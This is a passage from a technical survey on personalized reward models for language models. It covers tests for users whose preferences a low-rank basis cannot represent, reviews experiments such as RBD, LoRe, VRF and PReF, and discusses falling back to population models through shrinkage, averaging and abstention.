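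Pairs with an obvious winner help, because an attentive user gets them right. Ratings of preference strength also seem to help, given the gap between 74% and 59%. Reading behavior may be another clue. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found more disagreement among annotators who went back and forth between the responses at least twice, and less among those who reread the text. But it measured disagreement between people, so its results are only indirect evidence that an individual was undecided.

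### Circular and topic-dependent preferences

Suppose someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, each with probability 0.881. The three reward gaps around this cycle must add up to zero, so the best-fitting reward function sets them all to zero and predicts 50% for each pair. This person's log loss is 0.693 and their self-agreement is 79%, the same as B's. Repeated pairs show that the preferences are stable, but no new base function can represent them.

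*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes an alternative, the general preference model, which scores pairs of responses instead of giving each response its own reward. Before using it, the developer should check that the circle in the user's answers is real. Someone who answers by tossing a coin produces a circle in one out of four sets of three responses on average, so the user has to compare each pair more than once.

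Circles in pooled data aren't evidence that any one person's preferences are circular. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains that three people with perfectly consistent rankings can produce a circular majority. One person who uses different criteria on different occasions could produce a circle in a similar way. To build its circular test data, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) let the deciding criterion change from pair to pair, for instance from honesty to helpfulness. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains apparent circles in language models' choices as a mixture of consistent orderings, which may or may not also explain circles in people's choices.

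Topic-dependent preferences are easier to detect. A variant of B might want sources in medical answers and dislike them just as strongly in casual ones, with half of the comparisons on each topic. A single weight for sources leaves the log loss at 0.693, while separate weights for the two topics reduce it to 0.365. A score test on the product of topic and sources would detect this dependence.

It may be easier to ask the user when a preference applies. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 99.25% of 400 judgments about whether a stated preference was relevant to a situation. The situations were written for the benchmark, though, and real conversations are probably less clear-cut.

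### Changing preferences

If B liked sources in the first half of the comparisons and disliked them just as much in the second, even a model with a sources weight would have a log loss of 0.693, so B would look like C. Repeated pairs can distinguish them if some repeats fall within the same half and others fall in different halves. B would agree with himself 79% of the time within each half but only 21% of the time across the two halves, while C's agreement would be 50% in both cases.

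*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used this design to study choices between hypothetical kidney patients. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers departed from a person's usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on difficult pairs. These figures understate randomness because the usual choice is whichever came up more often. Someone who tossed a coin six times for the same pair would depart from their "usual" choice only about 34% of the time.

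Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The models' predictions agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Estimation error alone would cause about the same disagreement at any interval, so at least some people's preferences probably changed. Some people came to rely on fewer factors, while others seemed to vary at random. Prediction errors were 5% to 16% higher for people who were unstable by both measures than for stable people.

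Using an AI system can change what people prefer. Experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. Participants chose immediately after the conversation, so the experiments can't show whether the change lasts.

### Recording errors

If the software reverses a random 10% of answers, B appears to pick the better-sourced response 80% of the time instead of 88%, and B's self-agreement falls to 69%. B then looks like a less consistent person with the same taste. If the software reverses every answer, A's fitted weights become (−2, −1), but log loss and self-agreement stay the same, so the stored answers would not reveal the mistake. The formatting error in LoRe's released code instead made answers look more predictable than they were.

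Asking users to confirm their stored answers may not help. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not detect swapped preferences, and that reward models learned the resulting errors without any visible change in standard metrics. Comparing the stored data with a log of what the user saw and clicked is more reliable. Pairs with a known answer can also reveal swapped answers.

### Estimating how rational a person looks

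*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a similar problem with people who correct robots by hand. In its setting, a robot arm carries a cup and changes its objective when someone pushes it. Suppose a person pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. If the push also lowers the arm, the robot may wrongly learn to stay closer to the table.

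The robot assumes that a person chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(−β × cost). At β = 0 the person acts at random, and at high β they nearly always choose the best action. Designers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it from the effort of each push:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the push, u* is the weakest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions of the push. Pushing straight down lowers the cup efficiently, so it gives a high β̂, while a mostly sideways push that happens to lower the cup gives a low one. The robot uses earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew to convert β̂ into a probability that the push concerned a known feature. It learns less from the push when this probability is low.

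In pushes recorded from 12 people, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017). Twelve people then used the robot while it was learning. When its model lacked the relevant feature, estimating β didn't supply that feature, but it brought the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one than a fixed β did (p = 0.001). When the model included the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning with estimated β, but they didn't rate the robot as better at completing the task.

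*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to people who guide the arm through a whole task. The robot considered 19 combinations of feature weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. When 12 people kept the cup away from a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, ten of the demonstrations produced high values of β. When they kept it away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for every combination of weights. A somewhat noisy demonstration of a feature the robot did have gave a value in between.

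A careless enough person would also produce a low β. Bobu and colleagues concede that their method can confuse a missing feature with slight noise, and that it can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. People can also look irrational when the robot knows the feature but it is hard to demonstrate. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most participants lowered it gradually, while the robot's ideal path went straight down. The robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the goal clearly.

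The objection is decisive for comparisons. If the weight vector has length 1 and β multiplies it, β is the length of the ordinary fitted weights, which is 2.24 for A and zero for both B and C. The robot learns more from a push than from a click, because it can compare the push with easier ones that would have had the same effect. A single β per person is also crude because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, it stays the same across all contexts, even if the person is careful about medical questions and careless about small talk.

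The developer can measure rationality separately. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, give people a known goal and estimate β from how well they pursue it. They use four such goals with five questions each, and find that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. For language-model users, the developer could ask which of two responses is shorter. If B does well on 20 such questions and C does badly, carelessness explains C's poor fit but not B's. But a careful person with no real preferences would also do well, so the developer still needs repeated pairs to tell that person from B.

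### Confounded features

Formality becomes a better proxy for sources as the two coincide more often. Suppose B compares responses from a language model that usually cites sources when it writes formally, so the more formal response has more sources in 90% of comparisons. The signed fit gives B weights of (0, 1.42), with a log loss of 0.494 and an accuracy of 80%. Held-out comparisons of responses from the same language model give the same log loss and accuracy. B's self-agreement of 79% implies an accuracy limit between 79% and 88%, so 80% looks normal.

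If the developer switches to a language model whose formality and sources vary independently, accuracy drops to 50%, even though B's preferences haven't changed. The log loss rises to 0.925, much worse than guessing, because the reward model still gives the formal response an 80% chance of being preferred.

Bobu and colleagues observed this with their robot. From a different starting position, many of the paths that kept the cup away from a person's body also avoided the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Another demonstration, which avoided the body but ignored the laptop, left its confidence low.

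The evidence that separates sources from formality comes from the 10% of comparisons in which they conflict. A set of 20 comparisons has a 12% chance of containing no such conflict. The score test for sources now takes 12 comparisons instead of 7 to reach an expected z-score of 1.96, and the repeated-pair test takes 35 pairs instead of 12. If the two features coincide in every comparison, no test of the answers can separate them, however many answers the user gives.

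## What experiments on real and simulated users show

Personal weights greatly improve predictions for simulated users, but in most tests on real people's answers they help only slightly or not at all. Simulated users are more consistent than people, and researchers usually build them from a few shared criteria, so a low-rank model fits them unusually well.

### Who gave the answers

| Test data | Source of the preferences | Used by |
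|---|---|---|
| PRISM | People in 75 countries | Eldagla and colleagues, Lee and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | Eldagla and colleagues |
| TL;DR | Human annotators | Lee and colleagues |
| PReF's human study | 28 volunteers | Shenfeld and colleagues |
| Extended PRISM | GPT-4o, given a participant's profile | Shenfeld and colleagues |
| Attributes | GPT-4o, told to prefer two traits | Shenfeld and colleagues |
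| PersonalLLM | Ten reward models, singly or mixed | Lee and colleagues, Barreto and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | A formula with 13 features, or eight reward models | Barreto and colleagues |
| Planted preferences | A formula with ten concepts | Eldagla and colleagues |

Only the first four rows contain human judgments. A formula gives the same answer every time, whereas the ten people in the repeat study described earlier chose the same response only 68% of the time.

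The choice of pairs also makes some tests easier. For PersonalLLM, Lee and colleagues pair the response a simulated user scores highest out of eight with the one that user scores lowest. Eldagla and colleagues drop pairs when their simulated users are nearly indifferent between the two responses. High accuracy on such data is weak evidence of how well the same model would predict a person's answers.

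### Separating shared from personal weights

Eldagla and colleagues developed Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) to measure how much the personal part of a low-rank model contributes. They write each user's weights as

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is the user's deviation from it. If V holds the K base reward functions as directions in the frozen embedding, the reward is e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u). Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a population model with the single direction Vw̄. The resulting change in held-out accuracy shows what the personal weights were worth.

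They fit V, w̄ and all the δ_u together by minimizing the log loss plus

λ_pop ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ · (average of ‖Vδ_u‖² over users).

The penalty applies to the reward directions Vw̄ and Vδ_u, so it doesn't depend on which of the many equivalent bases the fit finds. With two penalties, the researchers can shrink the personal part without weakening the shared part. In their main search on validation data, the heaviest personal penalty they tried, λ_δ = 10, did best, although the settings differed by only about 0.1 percentage points.

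#### Simulated users with planted preferences

Eldagla and colleagues first tested whether the method finds personal preferences where they are known to exist. They simulated 60 users, who each like some of ten concepts and dislike others. All 60 judged responses from the same pool of 1,200, which gave 14,400 comparisons. The shared pool matters because if each user judged responses written to suit them, a single reward function could appear to personalize by learning to recognize those responses.

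The users disagree so much that no single direction can predict them all. In one run, a direction fitted to everyone was right 52.2% of the time, while a direction fitted to each user was right 91.1% of the time and the planted direction was right 100% of the time. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was right 40 percentage points more often than another user's. On these same users, LoRe with a single base function did no better than chance because its weights cannot be negative.

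The method could predict users' choices well without identifying each user's taste. Eldagla and colleagues checked whether each fitted direction was closest to the direction planted for that user, and for about half of the users it was closer to someone else's. Users can share enough likes and dislikes that one user's direction predicts many of another's choices.

#### People's answers

Eldagla and colleagues tested RBD on 200 Community Alignment users with at least 50 English-language comparisons each. The median user had 225 comparisons, far more than in most preference datasets. RBD predicted about 67% of held-out comparisons correctly, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model that supplied the embedding.

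The entire gain came from the population direction. The personal weights contributed −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs and numbers of base functions. Without the personal penalty, they contributed −0.12 points, again within the variation between runs, so the penalty wasn't suppressing a useful signal. The personal weights also didn't help the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons, or the 37 with at least 250.

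Eldagla and colleagues also fitted the model to 140 users, froze V and w̄, and learned only δ_u for the other 60.

| Comparisons from the new user | Population direction | With personal weights | Difference in points (± standard deviation over three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

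Adapting to the new user never helped on average. The losses are small compared with the variation between runs, so the table is stronger evidence that adapting didn't help than that it did harm.

These are averages, so they could hide a few users who gained a lot from personal weights and many who lost a little.

The earlier finding that a PRISM user's own direction predicts no better than another user's is weaker evidence than the Community Alignment result. PRISM has about a tenth as much data per user, and a heavy personal penalty makes all the fitted directions nearly the same, so swapping them changes little.

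The population direction depends on the population it was fitted to. The direction fitted to PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained reward model and 70.5% for a direction fitted to Community Alignment. These figures come from a separate single run.

#### A preference planted in PRISM

To test whether RBD could have detected personal preferences with so little data, Eldagla and colleagues planted a preference in PRISM's embeddings. They replaced the existing difference between each pair of responses along one direction with a difference of fixed size, so that one group of users consistently chose the response with more of the new quality and the other group chose the response with less. Each user had 15 comparisons.

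Accuracy rose from 54% without the planted difference to 83% with it. With a planted difference of this strength, a user's own direction was right 88% of the time, while the direction fitted to everyone was right 57% of the time. The results were almost the same whether the planted direction was random or represented confidence or fluency. Fifteen comparisons per user are therefore enough to recover some personal preferences.

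But the planted preference was unusually easy to find. All users cared about the same direction, so the model could learn it from everyone's answers together and then had to learn only its sign for each user. The preference was also strong, since even the smallest planted difference was half the length of a typical difference vector. If real differences were spread evenly over the embedding's 4,096 dimensions, the typical difference along any one of them would be 1/64 of that length. Real embeddings are less even, so the gap between planted and real differences is smaller along important directions, but the experiment doesn't show how weak a preference RBD could still detect. It also includes no user like user B from the running example, whose taste may be absent from everyone else's answers.

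#### Directions for named concepts

The score test for named concepts needs a direction in the embedding for each concept. Eldagla and colleagues built directions for six concepts by asking a language model for pairs of responses that differ in one quality, then repeated the process with another language model and the same prompts.

The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.95 for creativity, 0.93 for formatting and −0.25 for repetition, although both sets of repetition text looked correct on inspection. The average over the six concepts was 0.67. Sampling error doesn't explain the disagreement, because directions from two halves of the same model's text had similarities of at least 0.85.

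The test needs more comparisons when the direction is inaccurate. If the developer's direction for sources had a similarity of 0.67 with the one B's preferences follow, and the rest of it were unrelated to B's choices, B's expected z-score would reach 1.96 after about 15 comparisons instead of 7. If the similarity were near zero, the test would miss B. Eldagla and colleagues recommend averaging directions from several models or reporting which model wrote the text. Averaging seems safer for detecting misfit.

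### The errors in LoRe's released code

LoRe's accuracy on Community Alignment was about 61%, three points below the pretrained reward model's. With five or more base functions, LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons, so it had largely memorized them. RBD fitted only 72.5% but predicted new comparisons better. The evaluation somewhat favors RBD, because Eldagla and colleagues tuned RBD's penalties on validation data and ran LoRe without its optional penalty. They describe that setting as the most favorable to LoRe.

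These LoRe figures come from corrected code. The formatting error described earlier, which put brackets around rejected responses, inflated held-out accuracy and, according to Eldagla and colleagues, made every base function converge on the direction that encodes the formatting. After the correction, accuracy in that test only matched that of the pretrained reward model. Eldagla and colleagues write that private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the error affected the accuracies in the LoRe paper.

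They found another error in the released code's regularization. LoRe can pull its base functions toward the pretrained reward model's scoring direction, but the code loaded that model without its scoring layer and used a column from an internal layer instead. They corrected this too, and discarded the 151 of 12,999 conversation turns that had no rejected response.

The formatting error would also have kept the misfit tests from detecting users the model cannot represent. A basis that encodes the brackets predicts nearly every user's recorded choices, including those of B and of C, who answers at random, so residuals, held-out log loss and comparisons with richer models would all have suggested an excellent fit. A developer can check for such artifacts by reversing a random half of the recorded choices before preprocessing. Accuracy on held-out comparisons should then fall to 50%. If it doesn't,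 the model is predicting choices from something other than preference.

### Accuracy on seen and unseen users

Lee and colleagues compared their model, VRF, with earlier personalized models and with one Bradley-Terry reward model shared by all users. They averaged results over five runs. On TL;DR, each seen user had 150 training comparisons.

| Model | TL;DR, seen | TL;DR, unseen | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen |
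|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 61.5% | 60.4% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 58.7% | 56.7% | 59.6% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 61.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 62.3% | 61.0% | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 63.3% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 61.6% |

LoRe scored 59.7% on unseen PRISM users, half a point below the shared model. This agrees with the null result of Eldagla and colleagues. The score shows no sign of the formatting error, which would have made it far higher.

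VRF beats the shared model by 1.4 points on the same users. This gain is about three standard errors if the five runs are treated as independent, but they all use the same participants. It is unclear whether the personal weights produce the gain, since VRF also differs from the shared model in its training loss and architecture.

Several of Lee and colleagues' results suggest that other parts of the model matter at least as much as the user weights. VRF's largest lead over PAL on PRISM, 1.9 points, occurs when each user has given a single comparison, from which no model can learn much about a person. When they replaced VRF's loss with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss but kept the user weights, accuracy on unseen users fell to 58.1%, below the shared model's. Training only a small set of added parameters, instead of the whole language model, gave 60.6%. Scoring each user with someone else's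 VRF weights would settle the question and requires no new data.

TL;DR has unusually many comparisons per user, enough to examine individuals. Its 20 unseen users have about 1,146 held-out comparisons each, so the standard error of one person's accuracy is about 1.4 points, compared with 12.6 points for the median PRISM user in Eldagla and colleagues' test. The main results are averages over the 20 users, but a table with one row per person could show whether a few users account for LoRe's failures or it does slightly badly for everyone.

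#### Simulated users in PersonalLLM

Lee and colleagues gave each PersonalLLM user a random mix of ten existing reward models. In the most diverse setting, the mixes are so uneven that nearly every user follows just one model, while more users combine several in the least diverse setting.

| Model | Most diverse, seen | Most diverse, unseen | Least diverse, seen | Least diverse, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
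| Shared model | 90.3% | 90.5% | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% | 92.7% | 92.5% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% | 94.3% | 90.4% |
| VRF | 95.6% | 95.1% | 96.8% | 96.4% |

PReF's results in the most diverse setting look like misfit. It predicts seen users better than the shared model does but is 9.4 points worse on unseen ones, as if the basis represented only the training users.

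Misfit is unlikely to explain PReF's drop on unseen users, because seen and unseen users follow the same ten reward models. Seen users also supplied 45 comparisons each, while unseen users supplied only nine, too few to estimate several signed weights reliably. Lee and colleagues report that PReF's accuracy rises as new users supply more comparisons. LoRe loses less than a point, probably because its constraint leaves less room for extreme estimates. A developer who sees a drop like PReF's should compare seen and unseen users at equal numbers of comparisons before attributing the drop to the basis.

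#### Rankings that change with the data

The ranking of the methods depends heavily on the test. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how often simulated users from their Attributes data preferred a personalized response to the standard one. After 20 answers, the users preferred PReF's response 85% of the time, VPL's 80% and PAL's 61%. In Lee and colleagues' tests, PAL beat VPL on every dataset, and PReF was the least accurate of the personalized models on unseen PersonalLLM users.

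The results differed again in Ma and colleagues' experiments, where PAL was right 49% to 51% of the time, which is chance, while VPL scored between 58% and 67% and a shared Bradley-Terry model between 58% and 61%, depending on the subject. Their data contain one question per user, so they had to adapt the methods. A language model wrote both responses, one to meet the user's stated criteria and the other to violate them.

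None of these failures alone shows that a user lies outside the basis, since a method can also fail on a dataset because of its tuning, its training loss or the number of answers per person.

### PReF with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF used the first 15 comparisons to learn the person's weights. In the remaining 15, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a revision of it, selected to suit those weights.

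After giving PReF only 15 answers each, the volunteers preferred the personalized response 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. This is the most encouraging result with people. PReF's base functions came from simulated users whose tastes covered seven attributes, including length, formality and humor.

The width of the interval supports the earlier observation that some volunteers nearly always chose the personalized response while others were almost indifferent. If Shenfeld and colleagues computed the interval from the differences between volunteers, individual win rates had a standard deviation of about 26 points. Chance alone would produce about 12 points with 15 comparisons each, so most of the spread seems to reflect real differences between the volunteers.

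The study can't show what those differences were. An indifferent volunteer might care about something outside the seven attributes, like B, or might have been content with GPT-4o's standard style. The study also compared personalized responses only with the standard ones, so people may have liked the revised responses whoever they were meant for. Showing each volunteer some responses selected with another person's weights would have separated the effect of personalization from a general preference for the revisions.

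Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on extended PRISM, where GPT-4o judged responses on behalf of participants after reading their profiles. Personalized responses won 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten. Responses using system prompts that the participants had written won 61.9% of the time.

These gains are far larger than the models' gains on the participants' own answers. Win rates and prediction accuracy are different measures, but a language model that reads the same profile before every judgment is probably also more consistent than the person it describes. Extended PRISM also has the advantage that 50 simulated users judge each pair. Participants in the original data hardly ever judged the same responses, so it is harder to tell differences between people from differences between their prompts.

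### Held-out raters and held-out reward models

Barreto and colleagues tested their reward-feature model against two general-purpose language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which received the same ten comparisons per simulated user in a prompt. The reward-feature model was correct about 70% of the time, while both language models predicted the users' other choices no better than chance.

After learning from 30 comparisons per user, their model also chose among up to 40 candidate responses to each prompt. The simulated users preferred its choices to those of a shared reward model, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates.

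In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as simulated users. They trained on seven of eight simulated users for UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and responses, and on nine of ten for PersonalLLM. They then adapted to the remaining user with 50 comparisons. They kept only comparisons on which at least three of the simulated users disagreed with the majority. In most cases, the reward-feature model matched or significantly beat both a shared model and one that adapted only its last layer.

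The simulated users all judged by the same 13 features, but the held-out reward model doesn't have to be a mixture of the others, so this setup is closer to the misfit problem. However, all of these reward models were trained on pooled human preferences, so they tend to reward similar things. Where adaptation brought no gain, the held-out model may have rewarded something the basis lacked, or it may have been so close to the average that there was nothing to adapt. The score tests and richer models described earlier could have distinguished these cases.

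### Why personal weights add so little on human data

The simplest explanation for Eldagla and colleagues' null result is that the people in these datasets have similar preferences. The best support comes from Community Alignment, where users gave hundreds of comparisons each and removing the personal penalty made no difference. The same method also easily recovered preferences planted in simulated users. But these preferences were strong, and the simulated users never contradicted themselves. Eldagla and colleagues note that weaker preferences, or ones encoded differently, could exist.

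On PRISM, a shortage of data is at least as plausible an explanation. In the version with one direction removed and nothing planted, a user's own direction was right 54.2% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the direction fitted to everyone. Estimating a person's direction from 15 comparisons therefore lost more accuracy than it gained. PRISM users could have personal preferences worth a point or two of accuracy that this test would miss.

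The embedding may also lack the relevant information. It came from a reward model trained without distinguishing between users, and Barreto and colleagues found that such features represent individual differences poorly. Planting a preference in the embedding can't rule this out, because the embedding then contains that preference by construction. VRF trains its own features and does slightly better on PRISM, but this doesn't show that the embedding lacked the information, because the gain may not come from the user weights.

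Personal weights could also add almost nothing on average if many people have strong tastes but hardly any two share the same one. Eldagla and colleagues used at most 20 base functions for 200 users, so the basis could hold only a few of these tastes, and the model would miss a stable preference in nearly everyone. A null result for personal weights is therefore compatible with both very little misfit and a great deal of it.

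The Community Alignment result is good evidence that no strong tastes recorded by the embedding divide large groups of users. It is much weaker evidence about people like B.

### No test of the detectors

The experiments in this section measure average accuracy, calibration or win rates, not how often a misfit test is right. None includes both users known to fit the basis and users known to fall outside it. The closest is the robot study by Bobu and colleagues, which compared demonstrations of features in the robot's model with demonstrations of a feature the model lacked.

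The simulated users of Eldagla and colleagues would make it fairly easy to evaluate a misfit test directly. A researcher could learn the basis from users who are indifferent to one of the ten concepts, then apply the test to three groups of unseen users: those who care about the missing concept, those who care only about the other nine, and those who answer at random. At a 5% significance level, a sound test should flag about 50 of every 1,000 users whose tastes the basis can represent, and about the same share of those who answer at random. Its power is the share it flags of those who care about the missing concept.

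The researcher would have to check that the learned basis can represent the other nine concepts, since otherwise some correct detections would count as false alarms. Repeating the test with 10, 20 and 50 comparisons per user, and with some answers reversed at random, would show how much power it loses under more realistic conditions.

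## Falling back to a population model

When a user's personal weights look unreliable, the developer can use the population model's weights instead. For most people, this makes predictions only slightly worse on average, because personal weights improve them so little. Falling back is the right response when a user has given few answers, but it is often wrong for user B, because the population model can't represent B's preferences either and still makes confident predictions about them.

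### Three forms of fallback

In the formulas below, ŵ is the user's unpenalized fit, w̄ the population weights, and H the curvature of the user's total log loss at ŵ.

#### A hard switch

The developer computes how far the user's weights are from the population's, relative to their estimation error, and keeps them only if the distance is large:

d² = (ŵ − w̄)ᵀH(ŵ − w̄); use ŵ if d² > c, and w̄ otherwise.

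The threshold c can be set by comparing how much log loss each choice adds over as many new comparisons as the user has already answered. If the user's true weights are w, the population weights w̄ add about (w − w̄)ᵀH(w − w̄)/2, and the user's own estimated weights ŵ add about K/2 through estimation error. Noise in ŵ makes d² overestimate (w − w̄)ᵀH(w − w̄) by K on average. The user's own weights should therefore add less loss when d² − K > K, which gives c = 2K, the same threshold as Akaike's information criterion.

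With two base functions, c is 4, and 13.5% of users whose true weights equal the population's will exceed it by chance. A conventional 5% test would set the threshold at 5.99 and fall back more often. With eight base functions, the two thresholds are nearly the same, 16 and 15.5. With any hard switch, however, a user near the threshold can get quite different predictions after one more answer.

#### Shrinkage

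Shrinkage avoids the jump. The developer chooses the weights that minimize

(total log loss on the user's answers) + (λ/2)‖w − w̄‖².

With no answers, the result is w̄. As answers accumulate, the log loss term grows while the penalty stays fixed, so the weights move toward ŵ. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses this form for image generation, with a shared effect plus a penalized personal one. It recommends this form for users who give only a few comparisons.

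The right λ depends on how much people differ. If users' true weights scatter around w̄ with variance τ² in each direction, the Bayesian choice is λ = 1/τ². Empirical Bayes methods estimate τ² from the training users by taking the variance of their fitted weights and subtracting the part due to estimation error. If τ = 0.5, for example, λ should be 4. With 20 comparisons per user, estimation error adds about 0.34 to the variance of a typical user's fitted weights. A developer who forgets to subtract it will get a λ of about 1.7 and shrink users' weights too little toward w̄.

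James and Stein (1961) found a rule that takes the amount of shrinkage from the user's own data:

w̄ + (1 − (K − 2)/d²)(ŵ − w̄), for K of at least 3.

With eight base functions, the rule keeps a quarter of the user's deviation from w̄ when d² is 8, the average for someone whose true weights are w̄. It keeps 85% when d² is 40. When the estimates are roughly normal, the rule has a lower expected error than ŵ, whatever the user's true weights are.

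More data doesn't always weaken the penalty's effect. Eldagla and colleagues average the log loss over all comparisons and the personal penalty over all users. Multiplying their objective by the number of comparisons shows that each user's effective penalty is proportional to the average number of comparisons per user. If everyone answers twice as many questions, the penalty doubles and the personal weights are no freer than before. To make them freer, a developer has to lower λ_δ as the dataset grows.

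PReF uses the same penalty but shrinks toward zero instead of w̄, so a new user starts from a 50% prediction on every comparison rather than from the majority's tastes. *P-GenRM* (2026) clusters users' inferred preferences into prototypes and uses these as priors for new users with little feedback. If a new user belongs to one of these groups, the group is a better starting point than the whole population.

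#### Averaging by held-out likelihood

The developer can also keep several models and average their predicted probabilities:

p = Σ πⱼpⱼ, where πⱼ is proportional to aⱼ exp(−mℓⱼ).

Here ℓⱼ is model j's log loss on m held-out answers from the user, so exp(−mℓⱼ) is the likelihood of those answers. The starting weight aⱼ could be the share of past users for whom model j was best.

Suppose the developer has estimated A's own weights well and starts by giving them and the population weights equal shares of the average. After 15 held-out answers, the share for A's own weights is about 0.74 if the log losses match their expected values. Chance differences between the answers make this share vary widely, and it falls between 0.43 and 0.92 for about two thirds of such users. The average therefore moves slowly toward A's own weights, as it should with so little evidence.

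The list of models should include one that always predicts 50%. If the developer starts with equal weights on three models and updates the weights after each answer, the total log loss of their weighted average prediction exceeds that of the best model by at most ln 3, or 1.10. Over 100 comparisons this is at most 0.011 per comparison, so even for a user whom neither of the other models fits, the average does barely worse than always predicting 50%.

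### Scarce data is a different problem from misfit

When a user has given few answers, personal weights mostly fit noise, as in the example of user A and the few-shot tests of Eldagla and colleagues. More generally, Barreto and colleagues bound how far a fitted model's loss can exceed the best achievable loss, and this bound grows with the variety of functions the model can represent. If all users agree, letting the function vary by user raises the bound without lowering the best achievable loss.

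This argument assumes that the population model describes the user reasonably well, which may not be true for a misfit user. In the running example, the population weights are (1, 1, 0), which match a typical user's preferences exactly.

| Prediction | Log loss, typical user | Log loss, user B |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | 0.529 | 0.910 |
| Always 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Correct model | 0.529 | 0.365 |

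Falling back makes predictions for B worse by 0.217 per comparison than treating B's preferences as unknown, so a misfit test is a poor trigger for switching to the population model. When the score test for sources detects B, it shows that B has a preference outside the basis, but this is no reason to think that B shares the majority's preferences inside it. The distance d² is a better criterion because it directly compares B's weights with the population's. The rough formula that gave 14 comparisons for A implies that B's own near-zero weights predict better than the population's after about five.

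Shrinkage also moves B away from the population's tastes, but slowly. The table uses λ = 4 and roughly accounts for estimation error.

| Comparisons | Log loss, user A | Log loss, user B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.71 |

Shrinkage is the best available choice for A at 20 comparisons, since A's own weights would have a log loss of about 0.44 and the population weights 0.46. For B, predicting 50% throughout would have been better.

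#### How sure the developer has to be

Suppose the developer thinks that a flagged user is like B with probability q and otherwise typical. The population model's expected log loss is then 0.910q + 0.529(1 − q), which exceeds the 50% prediction's loss of 0.693 when q is above 0.43. The developer should prefer the 50% prediction only above that threshold.

A single test at the 5% level often doesn't meet this standard. In the earlier screening example, only about a quarter of the flagged users were real cases. At q = 0.25, the population model's expected log loss is 0.62, so it is still the better default for a flagged user. A second test on new comparisons would raise q well above 0.43 for users who fail both tests.

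#### What a flat prediction means in practice

A reward model that predicts 50% everywhere gives all candidate responses the same reward, so an application can't use it to choose among them. The application can instead return the language model's response without optimizing it for the user, or ask the user a question.

How much B gains from this depends on how sources relate to what the majority likes. If they are independent, B's log loss under the population model is bad, but the responses it selects are no worse for B than random ones. However, shorter responses probably cite less. Suppose the more concise response has fewer sources in three out of four comparisons, while formality is unrelated to either. The population model then picks the better-sourced response for B only 37.5% of the time, with ties split evenly, compared with 50% for a random choice. B's log loss rises to 1.10. Choosing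 from a larger set of candidates would increase the harm, because the selected response would be even shorter.

#### Abstaining on single comparisons

Selective prediction is the study of models that can decline to answer. In the simplest case, a mistake has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c. Under C. K. Chow's 1970 rule, the model should then answer only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − c.

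The rule works only if the probabilities are right for the user. With c = 0.2, the population model answers the half of comparisons in which it is 88% confident. On these, it is wrong 12% of the time for a typical user and 50% of the time for B, for whom abstaining would have been much better. If the developer applies the same rule to B's own fitted weights, which are near zero, it abstains on nearly every comparison. The developer should therefore base the decision to abstain on probabilities checked against this user's held-out answers.

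### Users who match no group in recommender systems

Recommender systems have a similar problem with "gray sheep", users who only partly agree with any group of other users. Many recommenders use matrix factorization, which predicts a rating from the product of a short user vector and a short item vector. A low-rank reward model combines user weights with base rewards in much the same way.

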